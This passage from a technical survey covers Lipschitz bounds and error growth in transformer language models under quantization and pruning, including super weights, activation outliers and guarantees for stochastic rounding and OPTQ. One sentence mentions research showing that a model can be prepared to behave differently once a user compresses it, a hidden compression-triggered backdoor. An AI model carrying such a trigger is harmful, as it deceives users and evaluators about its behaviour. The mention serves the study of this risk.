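(‖W_O‖/3) × max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) × (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖).

This stage needs the activation limits because ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ all grow with B. The feed-forward constant is at most ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖. The paper's formula also divides this product by 1.1289, which is a small error because the rescaled GELU can still have a slope of 1. Correcting it would raise the bound by a factor of at most 4.3 over 12 feed-forward layers. The bound for the whole model is the product of the factors for all the residual connections and the output layer.

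### A small model and a larger one

A small Lipschitz bound did not prevent good performance on Shakespeare's text. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with about two million parameters and three blocks to predict the next character. With a bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. A public baseline with six blocks and more training steps had a loss of 1.47, although its settings may not have been carefully tuned. Their best model had a loss of 1.20 and a bound of 6.02.

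The larger experiment starts from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of roughly GPT-2's size to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The experiment trains a model with 145 million parameters and 24 residual connections on web text. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct.

| Model | Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation entry |
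|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
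| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker than the baseline. Its loss corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for the baseline. The model with a cap of 16 matches the baseline, but it needed four times as much training text. Training diverged with the same architecture changes and no weight cap.

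No model in the table has a bound between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so the results do not show how much accuracy a bound of, say, 1,000 would allow. Spectral normalisation also enforced the cap only approximately, letting norms exceed it by around 10%, so a strict bound has to use the norms of the final weights.

### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

A rough calculation reproduces most of this number. If every matrix has a norm of 16, each attention sub-block multiplies the bound by about 2,700 × B², after the residual average. B grows about 47-fold with each transformer block and reaches 10²⁰ after twelve. Multiplying all the factors gives about 10²⁷⁴. With the norms capped at 8, the same calculation gives 10¹³⁷, close to the reported 10¹³⁴.

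About 221 of the 274 orders of magnitude come from the growth of B. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in the model was only 160, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case. An RMS cannot exceed the largest entry, so the RMS of the activations was also at most 160 on that batch. If someone could prove that B never exceeds 160 for any input, the calculation would give about 10¹⁰⁶.

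The remaining factor could be slack in the bound or real sensitivity. Measuring how far the outputs move under small input changes would give better evidence than small activations do, because a function with small outputs can still be very sensitive to its input.

Removing normalisation is part of the reason for the large bound. Normalisation would reset B before every sub-block, but each reset would introduce normalisation's own Lipschitz constant, which was up to 1,000 in the earlier example. By the same method, keeping normalisation would lower the bound to about 10¹²⁶ with weight norms of 16, but raise it from 10 to about 10⁴⁰ with weight norms of 1. Removing normalisation therefore lowers the bound only when the weight norms are small.

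### What a bound of 10 would give for compression

In the model with a weight cap of 1, no block magnifies an error in the residual stream, and the output layer multiplies it by at most 8. If compression adds an error of norm ε to each of the 73 matrices after the embedding, summing their effects bounds the RMS change in the logits at about 21ε. This estimate ignores products of errors and the small overshoot of the cap.

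If rounding errors behave like random noise, rounding a 768 by 768 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 to 8 bits on a single grid gives an ε of about 0.02, and the logits change by at most about 0.5 in RMS. Rounding to 4 bits gives an ε of about 0.4 and a limit of about 8. The logits of the original and rounded models each have an RMS of at most about 8, so they could never differ by more than about 16. Both limits are below this, so they are non-vacuous.

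Guaranteeing that the top token stays the same is harder, because an RMS limit averages over the whole vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a single logit can change by up to 224 times the RMS. If the rows of the output matrix have similar lengths, the factor falls to about 28. The limit for 8-bit weights is then about 13 per logit, which guarantees the top token only when its margin is above 26. The median margin in Wu and Xu's sample was 2.31, although their model is much larger and more accurate.

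Lowering the bound by rescaling the logits does not help. Dividing every logit by 10 reduces a bound of 10 to 1, but it also divides every margin by 10. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding guarantee for input changes measured by Euclidean length: a prediction cannot change if the input moves by less than the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. This distance depends only on the ratio of margin to constant, so rescaling the logits does not change it.

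For the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, the limit on how much changing an early layer's weights can change the output includes nearly all of that factor, so it is vacuous at any practical precision.

The small activations could still make such models easier to quantize in practice. An 8-bit grid from −160 to 160 has a step of about 1.3, while one covering the baseline's largest entry has a step of about 1,160. Part of this difference may come from the baseline's activation function, which squares its positive inputs. Newhouse and colleagues use 8-bit floating point for the matrix products in the linear layers, but they leave tests of low-precision training and inference to future work.

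### Work since then

Replacing κ = 1 in the earlier per-head bound with a value measured on real text would probably not tighten the bound much, because the bound uses the most sensitive attention row. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* measured how sensitive attention is to changes in its scores, in three early training runs of models with 774 million parameters. The average largest weight in an attention row rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every sampled layer, at least half of the sampled rows stayed close to the maximum sensitivity, κ = 1.

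Capping the operator norm may cause part of the accuracy loss. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* considers a matrix that expands d inputs to m hidden units. If its ordinary operator norm is at most s and it spreads its weight evenly, each unit's row has length at most s√(d/m). Adding units therefore weakens each one, and with m = 16d a row's length is at most s/4. In tests with a tight cap, models could not use extra width. Limiting the length of each row together with the operator norm allowed larger certified input changes at every width where the models reached 70% accuracy.

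*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies a weight constraint to larger language models: a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion, and a network with 200 layers. A weight constraint alone does not give a small Lipschitz bound for the whole model.

Researchers have had more success outside language modelling. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) train an image generator against a critic, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training collapsed when the critic was an ordinary transformer, but succeeded with a 54-million-parameter version that had capped weight norms, cosine attention and small residual branches. This version also led to better images than a convolutional critic of similar size. Its Lipschitz bound holds only where the lengths of queries and keys stay away from zero, because cosine attention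 divides by them.

*LipNeXt* (2026) trains Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers with billions of parameters, and the results keep improving with size. It avoids the attention problem by using simple shifts to move information between positions. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) keeps a form of attention and proves that, for any fixed context, regardless of length, the output moves no further than the query does. The Lipschitz constant for changes to the context is finite but can be larger than 1. Brau and colleagues report that no transformer has yet been certified against input changes as large as those convolutional networks can withstand.

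## Measurements on quantized and pruned language models

Rounding an ordinary language model's weights to 4 bits usually does little harm, even though the model was trained without a Lipschitz limit and the proved bounds for such models are useless at 4 bits. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) investigates why by tracking the error through these models block by block.

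### Error growth in a 4-bit model

The main test model was Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks. Its attention and feed-forward matrices were rounded to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, while its embeddings, normalisation and output matrix were left unchanged. NVFP4 gives every 16 consecutive weights a shared scale, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to the nearest of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. The original and quantized models were then given the same passages from three datasets, so both predicted each token from the same prefix.

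The rounding changes each matrix by about 9.5% in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A randomly initialised Qwen3-32B has almost exactly the same weight error, but the error in its final residual stream is 5.5 times as large as in the trained model, and 6.7 times as large relative to the stream's length. The size of the weight change therefore cannot explain why the trained model is more robust.

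Let e be the difference between the two models' residual streams before a block, and let a be the difference between what the block adds in the two models. The error after the block is e + a, and its squared length is

‖e + a‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖a‖² + 2 e·a.

If e and a are perpendicular, their squared lengths add. If the dot product e·a is negative, the new error cancels part of the inherited one. In the random model, the dot-product term was at most 0.16% of ‖a‖² at every block. In the trained model, the dot product was negative in 82.5% of blocks, and over the first 48 blocks the dot-product term cancelled 50.2% of the total contributed by ‖a‖².

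Chen and colleagues derive a similar recurrence for the error relative to the stream's length. This relative error matters more than the absolute error because normalisation rescales the stream. Across all 64 blocks, opposing errors cancelled 63.4% of the relative error that the blocks would otherwise have added, and growth in the stream's length offset another 18.4%.

They then changed the direction of a in blocks 17 to 48 without changing its length at any block. Making a perpendicular to e multiplied the final relative error by 2.94, and reversing a wherever it opposed e multiplied the final error by 8.41. Some of this increase is indirect, because a block that receives a larger error also produces a larger one. Removing the cancellation multiplied the mean squared relative error by 4.8 in Qwen3-8B and by 8.4 in the larger model.

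The cancellation could come from the rounding of a block's own weights or from the block's response to its altered input. To separate the two, the researchers fed the original input to the rounded block. The response to the altered input produced 99.9% of the cancellation, although the two effects were similar in size. The source of the incoming error seems to matter little, since the same pattern appeared when they rounded only the activations and when they replaced round-to-nearest with GPTQ or with AWQ, which rescales weights according to the activations they multiply. In checkpoints from two other model families, the cancellation is almost absent at the start of training and develops later. Why training produces it is an open question.

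The error also depends on the input text. In the later blocks, it grew faster on mathematics problems than on ordinary web text, mainly because the residual stream had a smaller norm, which made each block's addition larger relative to it. Rescaling the additions to match the proportions on web text roughly halved the final mean squared relative error, from 0.121 to 0.062.

### Why norm-based bounds miss the cancellation

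The layer-swapping sum adds the lengths of e and a as if they always pointed in the same direction, so it is the same whether a cancels part of e or adds to it. A branch that adds −0.5v to the residual stream v halves an incoming error, while one that adds 0.5v makes it 1.5 times as large. Both branches have Lipschitz constant 0.5, so the bound must allow for a factor of 1.5 in both cases.

The reversal experiment measures part of this slack. Reversing an error does not change its length, so the reversed errors satisfy the same inequalities as the real ones. Any bound built from those inequalities must therefore hold for the reversed errors too. For Qwen3-32B, this makes such a bound at least 8.41 times the actual relative error on average.

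The random model has almost no cancellation, yet its error grows only about as fast as ℓ^0.8 over ℓ blocks. Its errors are nearly perpendicular, so they add up slowly. For example, 64 errors of equal length have a combined length 8 times that of one error if they are perpendicular, and 64 times if they are aligned. This factor of eight is small compared with the exponential growth that the layer-swapping sum predicts, so most of the slack must have another source. Besides alignment, the sum assumes that every block magnifies its incoming error as much as its norm allows.

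A proof could use the cancellation if it bounded the direction of each block's response as well as its size. Suppose a branch has Lipschitz constant L, and its response r to any incoming error e satisfies e·r ≤ −c‖e‖². The block then multiplies the size of an error by at most √(1 − 2c + L²) instead of 1 + L. If c and L are both 0.5, this bound falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

The measurements do not establish such an inequality, because they are averages over the errors that rounding happened to produce, and a proof needs the inequality to hold for every possible error. Even the average was not negative in about one block in six. Chen and colleagues also excluded the 0.28% of positions where the lengths of the two residual streams differed by more than half at some block. A worst-case bound has to cover these positions too, and including them lowered the average share of added error that cancelled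 from 50.4% to 30.4% across the tested models and datasets.

### From hidden error to changed tokens

In Qwen3-32B, the final residual stream had an average relative error of about 0.245. Most of this error was a change in direction. After the final normalisation, the hidden vector turned by 12.5° on average, while its length changed by 3.7%.

Each logit depends on the angle between the hidden vector and the token's row in the output matrix. That angle changed by 0.16° on average, about 1/79 of the hidden vector's rotation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of any rotation is perpendicular to a given row. Chen and colleagues show that if the direction of rotation is random, the expected ratio of the hidden vector's rotation to the change in angle is about √(πd/2), which is about 90 for this model.

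In the earlier example, with d = 4096, a hidden vector of length 64 and output rows of length 1, a rotation of 12.5° can change a logit by up to about 14, but only if the vector turns directly towards or away from the token's row. If it turns in a random direction, a typical logit changes by only about 0.17. A bound that uses only the length of the hidden error cannot be lower than about 14.

The table shows the effect on Qwen3-32B's predictions. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same.

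| Text | Increase in loss | KL divergence | Positions where the top token changes | Share of the top ten tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.019 | 0.045 | 10.7% | 88.7% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.034 | 0.090 | 12.7% | 84.9% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.040 | 0.079 | 8.3% | 83.9% |

Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. Accuracy on WinoGrande fell by 2.4 points, while accuracy on two other benchmarks rose slightly. Top tokens can change far more often than benchmark scores because a change may just replace one word with an equally good one, and because new correct answers offset new mistakes in a benchmark average.

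These changes matter more for the half-margin rule, which is meant to guarantee identical text. If the top token changed independently at 10% of positions, the two models would have only about a 0.5% chance of agreeing on 50 tokens in a row. The chance under greedy decoding is probably higher, because models' predictions tend to be more confident on text they generate themselves. Chen and colleagues studied only single predictions on existing text.

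### From logit changes to KL divergence

Let pᵢ be the original model's probability for token i, and let Δzᵢ be the change in that token's logit. The KL divergence between the original and compressed predictions is exactly

KL = log(Σᵢ pᵢ e^(Δzᵢ)) − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ.

For small changes, this is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability:

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − m)², where m = Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ.

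The KL divergence has no first-order term in the logit changes, so halving every change divides it by about four. Suppose two tokens each have probability 1/2, and their logits change by 0.1 and −0.1. The variance of the changes is 0.01, and the KL divergence is about 0.005. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the same changes give a KL divergence of only about 0.0002. A model's prediction is therefore least affected where one token already has most of the probability.

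Sharma and Dobek (2026), in *QAM-W*, derive the same approximation and bound its terms. The second-order term is at most ‖Δz‖²/4, where ‖Δz‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of logit changes, and the neglected terms add at most ‖Δz‖³/3. These bounds are very loose for a large vocabulary. If each of 152,064 logits changes by 0.1, up or down, ‖Δz‖ is about 39, so the first bound is about 380 and the second about 20,000.

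The spread of the logit changes gives a much tighter bound. By Hoeffding's lemma, the KL divergence is at most the squared spread divided by 8. This holds for changes of any size, without dropping any terms. In the same example the spread is 0.2, so the KL divergence is at most 0.005.

*QAM-W* tests the approximation indirectly, by measuring how KL divergence changes with bits per weight rather than comparing it with measured logit changes. Sharma and Dobek combine the approximation with a model of their quantizer's error and a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network. They do not estimate that constant, because they consider such constants for transformers usually too loose to be useful. The theory predicts that each extra bit per weight halves the error and so divides the KL divergence by four. Across several quantizers, the KL divergence fell from about 0.1 at 4 bits to about 0.001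 at 8.1 bits, a factor of about 3.2 per bit.

They also compared KL divergence with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for 37 combinations of method and model. The two measures ranked the combinations almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This makes KL divergence a good summary of the damage, but the comparison does not test the step from logits to KL divergence. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that step by showing that approximations of the same kind reproduced how the changes in log-probability grew from the most likely tokens to the least likely ones.

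### Similar weight changes, different damage

The damage from rounding also varies widely between models. Sharma and Dobek rounded the feed-forward weights of three models to the nearest 4-bit value. Perplexity rose by 1.9% for Mistral-7B, 5.6% for TinyLlama and 24.6% for Qwen2.5-3B.

Layers of the same model also differ in how much weight error affects their output. Across 96 feed-forward matrices in Mistral-7B, the ratio of relative output error to relative weight error ranged from 0.55 to 5.53 with AWQ, so the same relative weight error could produce ten times as much relative output error in one layer as in another. With GPTQ, which uses sample inputs to choose its rounding, the ratio stayed between 0.24 and 0.69.

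Studies of pruning usually report perplexity and benchmark scores without tracing the error through the layers. By a rough calculation, if a matrix's weights are normally distributed, setting the 20% smallest in magnitude to zero changes the matrix by about 6.5% in Frobenius norm, somewhat less than NVFP4 rounding does. Removing the smallest half changes it by about 27%.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that someone can prepare a model to behave differently once a user compresses it. Its benchmark scores come from models prepared in this way, so ordinary models may lose more or less accuracy. Wanda, one of the methods in the table, removes weights whose product with their typical input is small. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. The "2:4" pattern removes two of every four neighbouring weights.

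| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B, average of five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B, programming | Gemma2-9B, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| Smallest weights, 20% | 66.0 | 64.0 | 69.9 |
| Wanda, 20% | 72.0 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 71.7 | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 58.0 | 35.4 | 59.0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 (also 50%) | 38.9 | 5.5 | 39.5 |

Removing 20% of the weights usually does little harm, while removing half does considerable harm. This fits the rough calculation. It is also consistent with earlier research cited in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), which found that models can lose 30 to 50% of their weights before performance suddenly collapses. The damage depends on more than sparsity, the share of weights removed. The 2:4 pattern removes as many weights as ordinary 50% pruning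 but lowers the scores much further.

A smaller weight change can do more damage than a larger one. Among methods that set a given number of weights to zero and leave the rest alone, removing the smallest weights changes the matrices least in Frobenius norm. Wanda must therefore change them at least as much, but at 20% sparsity Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.0 with Wanda and 66.0 with the smallest weights removed. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) also found that removing the smallest weights routinely gave the highest perplexity. Wanda kept most of the models in that study close to their original perplexity, but raised Falcon-7B's from 19.93 to 85.68.

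*PIP* (2025) removes whole transformer blocks, which is equivalent to zeroing everything they add to the residual stream. OPT-1.3B has 24 blocks and a perplexity of 16.9. Removing three blocks raised its perplexity to 20.4, removing five raised it to 38.7, and removing seven raised it to 98.9. These are loss increases of 0.19, 0.83 and 1.77. The loss rose by about 0.06 per block for the first three removed and about 0.47 per block for the last two. Some of this acceleration is expected because the method is designed to keep the most important blocks.

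### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that in some models, setting a single weight to zero can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a weight a super weight. Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights does only marginal harm, even when some are larger than the super weight.

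Super weights are typically in a block's second feed-forward matrix, which writes to the residual stream. They produce a rare, very large activation that persists through later blocks. They are easy to find because a single run of the model shows where this activation first appears.

Normalisation may be one reason removing a super weight does so much damage. Suppose a residual vector has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1. Its root-mean-square entry is about 15.7, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.06. If the large entry disappears, the root mean square falls to 1, and the ordinary entries become about 16 times as large after normalisation. This greatly changes the input to every later block that uses the vector.

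Subramanian and colleagues set the super weights listed by Yu and colleagues to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, close to the roughly 50,000 it would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options each, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore greatly understate the damage to a model's text prediction. The smaller OLMo-1B's accuracy on the same questions fell from about 61% to 27%, close to chance.

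In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues selected weights by size alone, and removing those weights had no measurable effect. Size is therefore not enough to identify super weights, and those models may still have some. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights always produced the largest activation spikes across 1,000 passages of text. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports that setting a single entry of an early feed-forward matrix to zero in a version of OLMo-1B caused a catastrophic rise in perplexity.

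### Activation outliers

Large activations cause a different problem when a model rounds its activations as well as its weights. As with weights, one outlier widens the step for every value that shares its scale. With 8 bits and a largest entry of 1,000, the step is about 7.9, so every entry smaller than about 3.9 in magnitude becomes zero.

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) measured this effect in BERT-base, an early language model trained here for a two-way classification task. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits reduced accuracy from 89.66% to 54.33%, barely better than guessing. Keeping some of the most sensitive layers in 16 bits restored it to 89.42%. Limiting the quantization range to exclude the most extreme 0.1% of activations instead lowered accuracy further, to 50.54%, which suggests that the outliers carry information necessary for the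 task. The study covers only one small model and one task.

Finer scales can prevent most of the damage from activation outliers. With a separate scale for every 16 values, an outlier reduces the precision of at most 15 others. When Chen and colleagues rounded only the activations of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits this way, the top token changed at 10.0% of positions, compared with 10.6% when they rounded only the weights.

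Outliers also show that real inputs can come close to a layer's worst case. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that tokens with unusually long vectors arise when a layer's input lines up with the direction that the layer's linear approximation stretches most. Bounds based on the operator norm assume this alignment, which is realistic for these tokens but pessimistic for most others.

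### What a bound over many weight changes has to include

Super weights limit how small some worst-case bounds can be. Setting a super weight to zero ruins the model, but it can be a small change to the matrix. If the super weight is 50 times the typical size of an entry in a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, zeroing it changes the matrix by 50/√(4,096 × 11,008), or about 0.7%, in Frobenius norm, compared with 9.5% for NVFP4 rounding. A bound that holds for every weight change with a Frobenius norm no larger than the rounding's must therefore be at least as large as the output change from zeroing the super weight.

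The rise in perplexity sets a minimum size for any valid bound on the logit changes. A thousandfold increase means that the average loss rises by about 6.9. A token's log-probability cannot change by more than the spread of the logit changes, which is at most twice the largest of them. At least one logit must therefore have moved by about 3.5 or more at some position, and no valid bound for such a model can be smaller than that. Under the half-margin rule, such a bound could guarantee that the top token stays the same only where the margin is above 6.9, about three times the median in Wu and Xu's sample.

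Part of the gap between worst-case bounds and typical measurements is therefore real. That part is small for the bounds calculated earlier, because many of them exceed even the ceiling of 128 by dozens of orders of magnitude.

Whether a bound that covers rounding errors must also cover removing the super weight depends on how the bound measures weight changes. In units of the typical weight, setting the super weight to zero is a change with operator norm 50, while independent rounding errors with the same Frobenius norm as NVFP4's have an operator norm of only about 16. A bound for all changes up to that size in operator norm would have to cover shrinking the super weight by a third, but not removing it. A bound for a box of rounding errors would have to cover the removal only if half a rounding step were at least as large as the super weight. The box still contains the combinations of aligned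 errors that made the earlier interval bounds so large.

Ordinary rounding also tends to preserve super weights. In NVFP4, the largest weight in each group of 16 sets the scale and maps to the highest grid value, so its only error comes from rounding the scale, which changes the weight by at most about 6%. This limit applies to any super weight that is the largest in its group, and a bound for one finished checkpoint can use it.

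## Bounds that hold with high probability

A bound that may fail with some small probability can be much smaller than a worst-case bound, which has to cover rounding errors that all add up in the same direction and inputs that almost never occur. The meaning of that probability depends on whether the rounding, the input or the sample of test examples is random.

| What is random | What the guarantee covers | What falls outside |
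|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Inputs fixed before the rounding, for nearly all possible rounding outcomes | Inputs chosen by someone who has seen the rounded weights |
| Input | Nearly all inputs from a stated distribution, for one compressed model | Rare and adversarial prompts, and other distributions |
| Test sample | The failure rate on the distribution that supplied the tests, at a stated confidence | Any particular prompt, and other distributions |

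### Why random errors grow like √n

Stochastic rounding moves a number to one of the two nearest grid points at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. On a grid of whole numbers, 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, whereas round-to-nearest always gives 2.

If n errors each lie between −1 and 1, their sum can be as large as n. But if the errors are independent and average zero, the sum is typically at most about √n, which is 64 for n = 4,096. The square of the sum consists of the n squared errors plus the products of all pairs. Those products average zero, so the squared sum averages at most n. The same holds without full independence, as long as each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, which stochastic rounding ensures.

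Stochastic rounding has the drawback of larger individual errors. It can move a number by almost a whole step s. For a number at a random position between two grid points, its mean squared error is s²/6, twice that of round-to-nearest.

For stored weights, take the earlier example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a step of 0.01 and a normalised input vector x of length 64. In the worst case, round-to-nearest can change one output entry by about 16. With stochastic rounding, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an entry changes by t or more to

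2 exp(−2t² / (s²‖x‖²)).

The chance that any of the 4,096 outputs changes by more than 2.2 is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is below one in a million.

Covering more inputs raises the limit slowly at first, because the limit depends only on the logarithm of their number. In a model with rotary position encoding, the vectors that enter the first attention layer depend only on the token, so a list of the 152,064 vocabulary tokens covers every possible text at that layer and raises the limit only to 2.7. In later layers, each vector depends on the whole text so far. Covering every text of 1,000 tokens would raise the limit to about 50, which exceeds the worst case for round-to-nearest.

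The guarantee also fails for inputs chosen after the rounding. A vector of the same size whose signs match the errors in one row of the matrix changes that row's output by about 11. This does not establish whether any text produces such a vector inside a model.

Random rounding barely tightens a bound on the whole network. It reduces the local error in each layer, here by a factor of about seven, but doesn't change the later layers' Lipschitz constants, which multiply local errors by about 3.7 × 10¹¹ in the earlier example with 64 sub-blocks. The errors also stop averaging zero after a nonlinear function. If a ReLU's exact input is 0 and the error is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the output is 0.1 or 0, which averages 0.05.

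### Stochastic rounding in DistilGPT-2

Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, apply the √n argument to the arithmetic a model performs while it runs. They leave the stored weights alone and round the result of every multiplication and addition to t significant bits. Let u = 2^(1−t) be the gap between 1 and the next larger number. For a linear layer with input h, weights W and bias b, whose sums have n terms, they prove that with probability at least 1 − α the error in the output is at most

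√(((1 + u²)^(n+1) − 1)/α) × ‖ |h||W| + |b| ‖.

The longest sums in the model are in the second feed-forward matrix, where n = 3,072. For small u and a failure probability of 5%, the factor in the high-probability bound is about 248u, compared with about 1,537u in the worst-case bound for round-to-nearest.

The proof bounds the average squared error and then applies Markov's inequality, which gives a loose bound at high confidence. For failure probabilities below about 0.13%, the stochastic bound is larger than the worst-case bound for round-to-nearest. Both bounds also have large factors at low precision. With 7 significant bits, the stochastic factor is 4.7 and the round-to-nearest factor is 2.4 × 10¹⁰. The stochastic factor multiplies a norm at least as large as the exact output, so even a factor of 4.7 allows an error several times the size of the output.

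The theorem covers one linear layer. For the whole network, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro instead measured the perplexity of DistilGPT-2, a six-block version of GPT-2, on 1,020 positions of WikiText-2. Its perplexity at full precision was 62.5.

| Where they reduced precision | Significant bits | Stochastic rounding | Round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 6 | 72.0 | 137.9 |
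| Final output matrix | 6 | 5,054 | 519 |
| Whole model | 8 | 139.3 | 97.7 |

Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro attribute the difference to the inputs each matrix receives and to how the errors affect the logits. The second feed-forward matrix receives mostly positive numbers from GELU, so round-to-nearest errors tend to share a sign and build up. The final output matrix receives centred numbers, so the errors largely cancel even without random rounding. Stochastic rounding there mainly adds noise that changes the differences between logits. Noise from the feed-forward layers mostly shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

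A mixed scheme that used stochastic rounding only in the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers did better than round-to-nearest alone. With 6 bits in those matrices and 8 to 11 bits in the other large ones, its perplexity was 69.0, compared with 96.1 for round-to-nearest at the same precisions.

### Guarantees for OPTQ and Qronos

*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first quantitative error bounds for OPTQ, a quantizer also known as GPTQ. Let X be a matrix with one row per calibration token and one column per input feature, let w be the weights for one output, and let q be their rounded values. After rounding each weight, OPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to bring the output on the calibration tokens as close as possible to Xw.

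Suppose two features are identical on every calibration token, both weights are 0.3, and the grid consists of whole numbers. Round-to-nearest rounds both weights to 0, so their sum falls from 0.6 to 0. OPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.6, and rounds that to 1, so the sum is off by 0.4 instead of 0.6.

In general, a rounding error matters only to the extent that later features cannot compensate for it. Let rⱼ be the error from rounding the j-th weight, and let dⱼ be the distance from the j-th column of X to the nearest combination of later columns. If no column is a combination of the others, then

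‖Xw − Xq‖² = Σⱼ rⱼ² dⱼ².

The uncompensated errors are perpendicular to each other, so their squared magnitudes add even without randomness. With step s and N features, the total error is at most s/2 times the Frobenius norm of X. The bound for round-to-nearest is (s/2)√N ‖X‖. The OPTQ bound is never larger, and the ratio between the two approaches √N as the features become perfectly correlated.

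This deterministic result bounds only the total error over all calibration tokens, so a single token could have most of it. It also assumes an unlimited grid, but OPTQ's adjustments can push weights beyond a real grid's end points. Zhang and colleagues construct cases in which a rounded weight exceeds the original range by about √N steps.

With stochastic rounding, they prove that this excess is at most of the order of √(log N) steps, with high probability and suitable regularisation. They also limit the error in every output on every calibration token. For m tokens and N′ outputs, no entry changes by more than

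s √(2π ln(√2 m N′/ε)) × maxⱼ dⱼ

with probability at least 1 − ε. This limit can be large, because dⱼ is measured over all the calibration tokens together. Suppose there are 262,144 tokens, 4,096 uncorrelated features with entries of typical size 1, and 4,096 outputs. With a step of 0.01 and ε of one in a million, the limit is about 76. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2.7 for plain stochastic rounding on the same tokens. The OPTQ guarantee is therefore strong only if the features are correlated enough for the adjustments to compensate.

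Qronos, a newer quantizer, also corrects errors inherited from earlier layers. If X and X̃ contain a layer's calibration activations in the original and partly quantized models, the layer inherits the error Xw − X̃w before its own weights w are rounded. OPTQ's bound includes all of this error. The bound for Qronos includes only what remains after two projections remove parts that the layer's weights can correct. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Qronos's better results in practice. The bound does not limit how large earlier layers can make the inherited error.

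Gadhikar and colleagues build on a related guarantee for a modified GPTQ, which uses stochastic rounding and restricts the adjustments so that weights stay on the grid with high probability. The guarantee bounds a layer's average squared error over the input distribution. The worst-case bound for round-to-nearest contains the number of inputs times the largest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix. The guarantee for the modified GPTQ replaces this product with a logarithm times a quantity no larger than the sum of the eigenvalues.

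The replacement helps only if a few directions dominate the inputs. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at 4 bits and 99% confidence, the new bound is about 15 times larger than the old one if all directions are equally strong, and about 140 times smaller if one direction has half of the average squared length.

All these guarantees apply to a single layer. Zhang and colleagues note that Lipschitz activation functions would let them extend their results to a whole feed-forward network, but they leave transformers to future work. Their error bounds also apply only to the calibration tokens. On new inputs, the average squared error has an extra term that depends on how much the weights changed and how closely the calibration set's second moments match those of the new inputs.

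### Inputs drawn from a distribution

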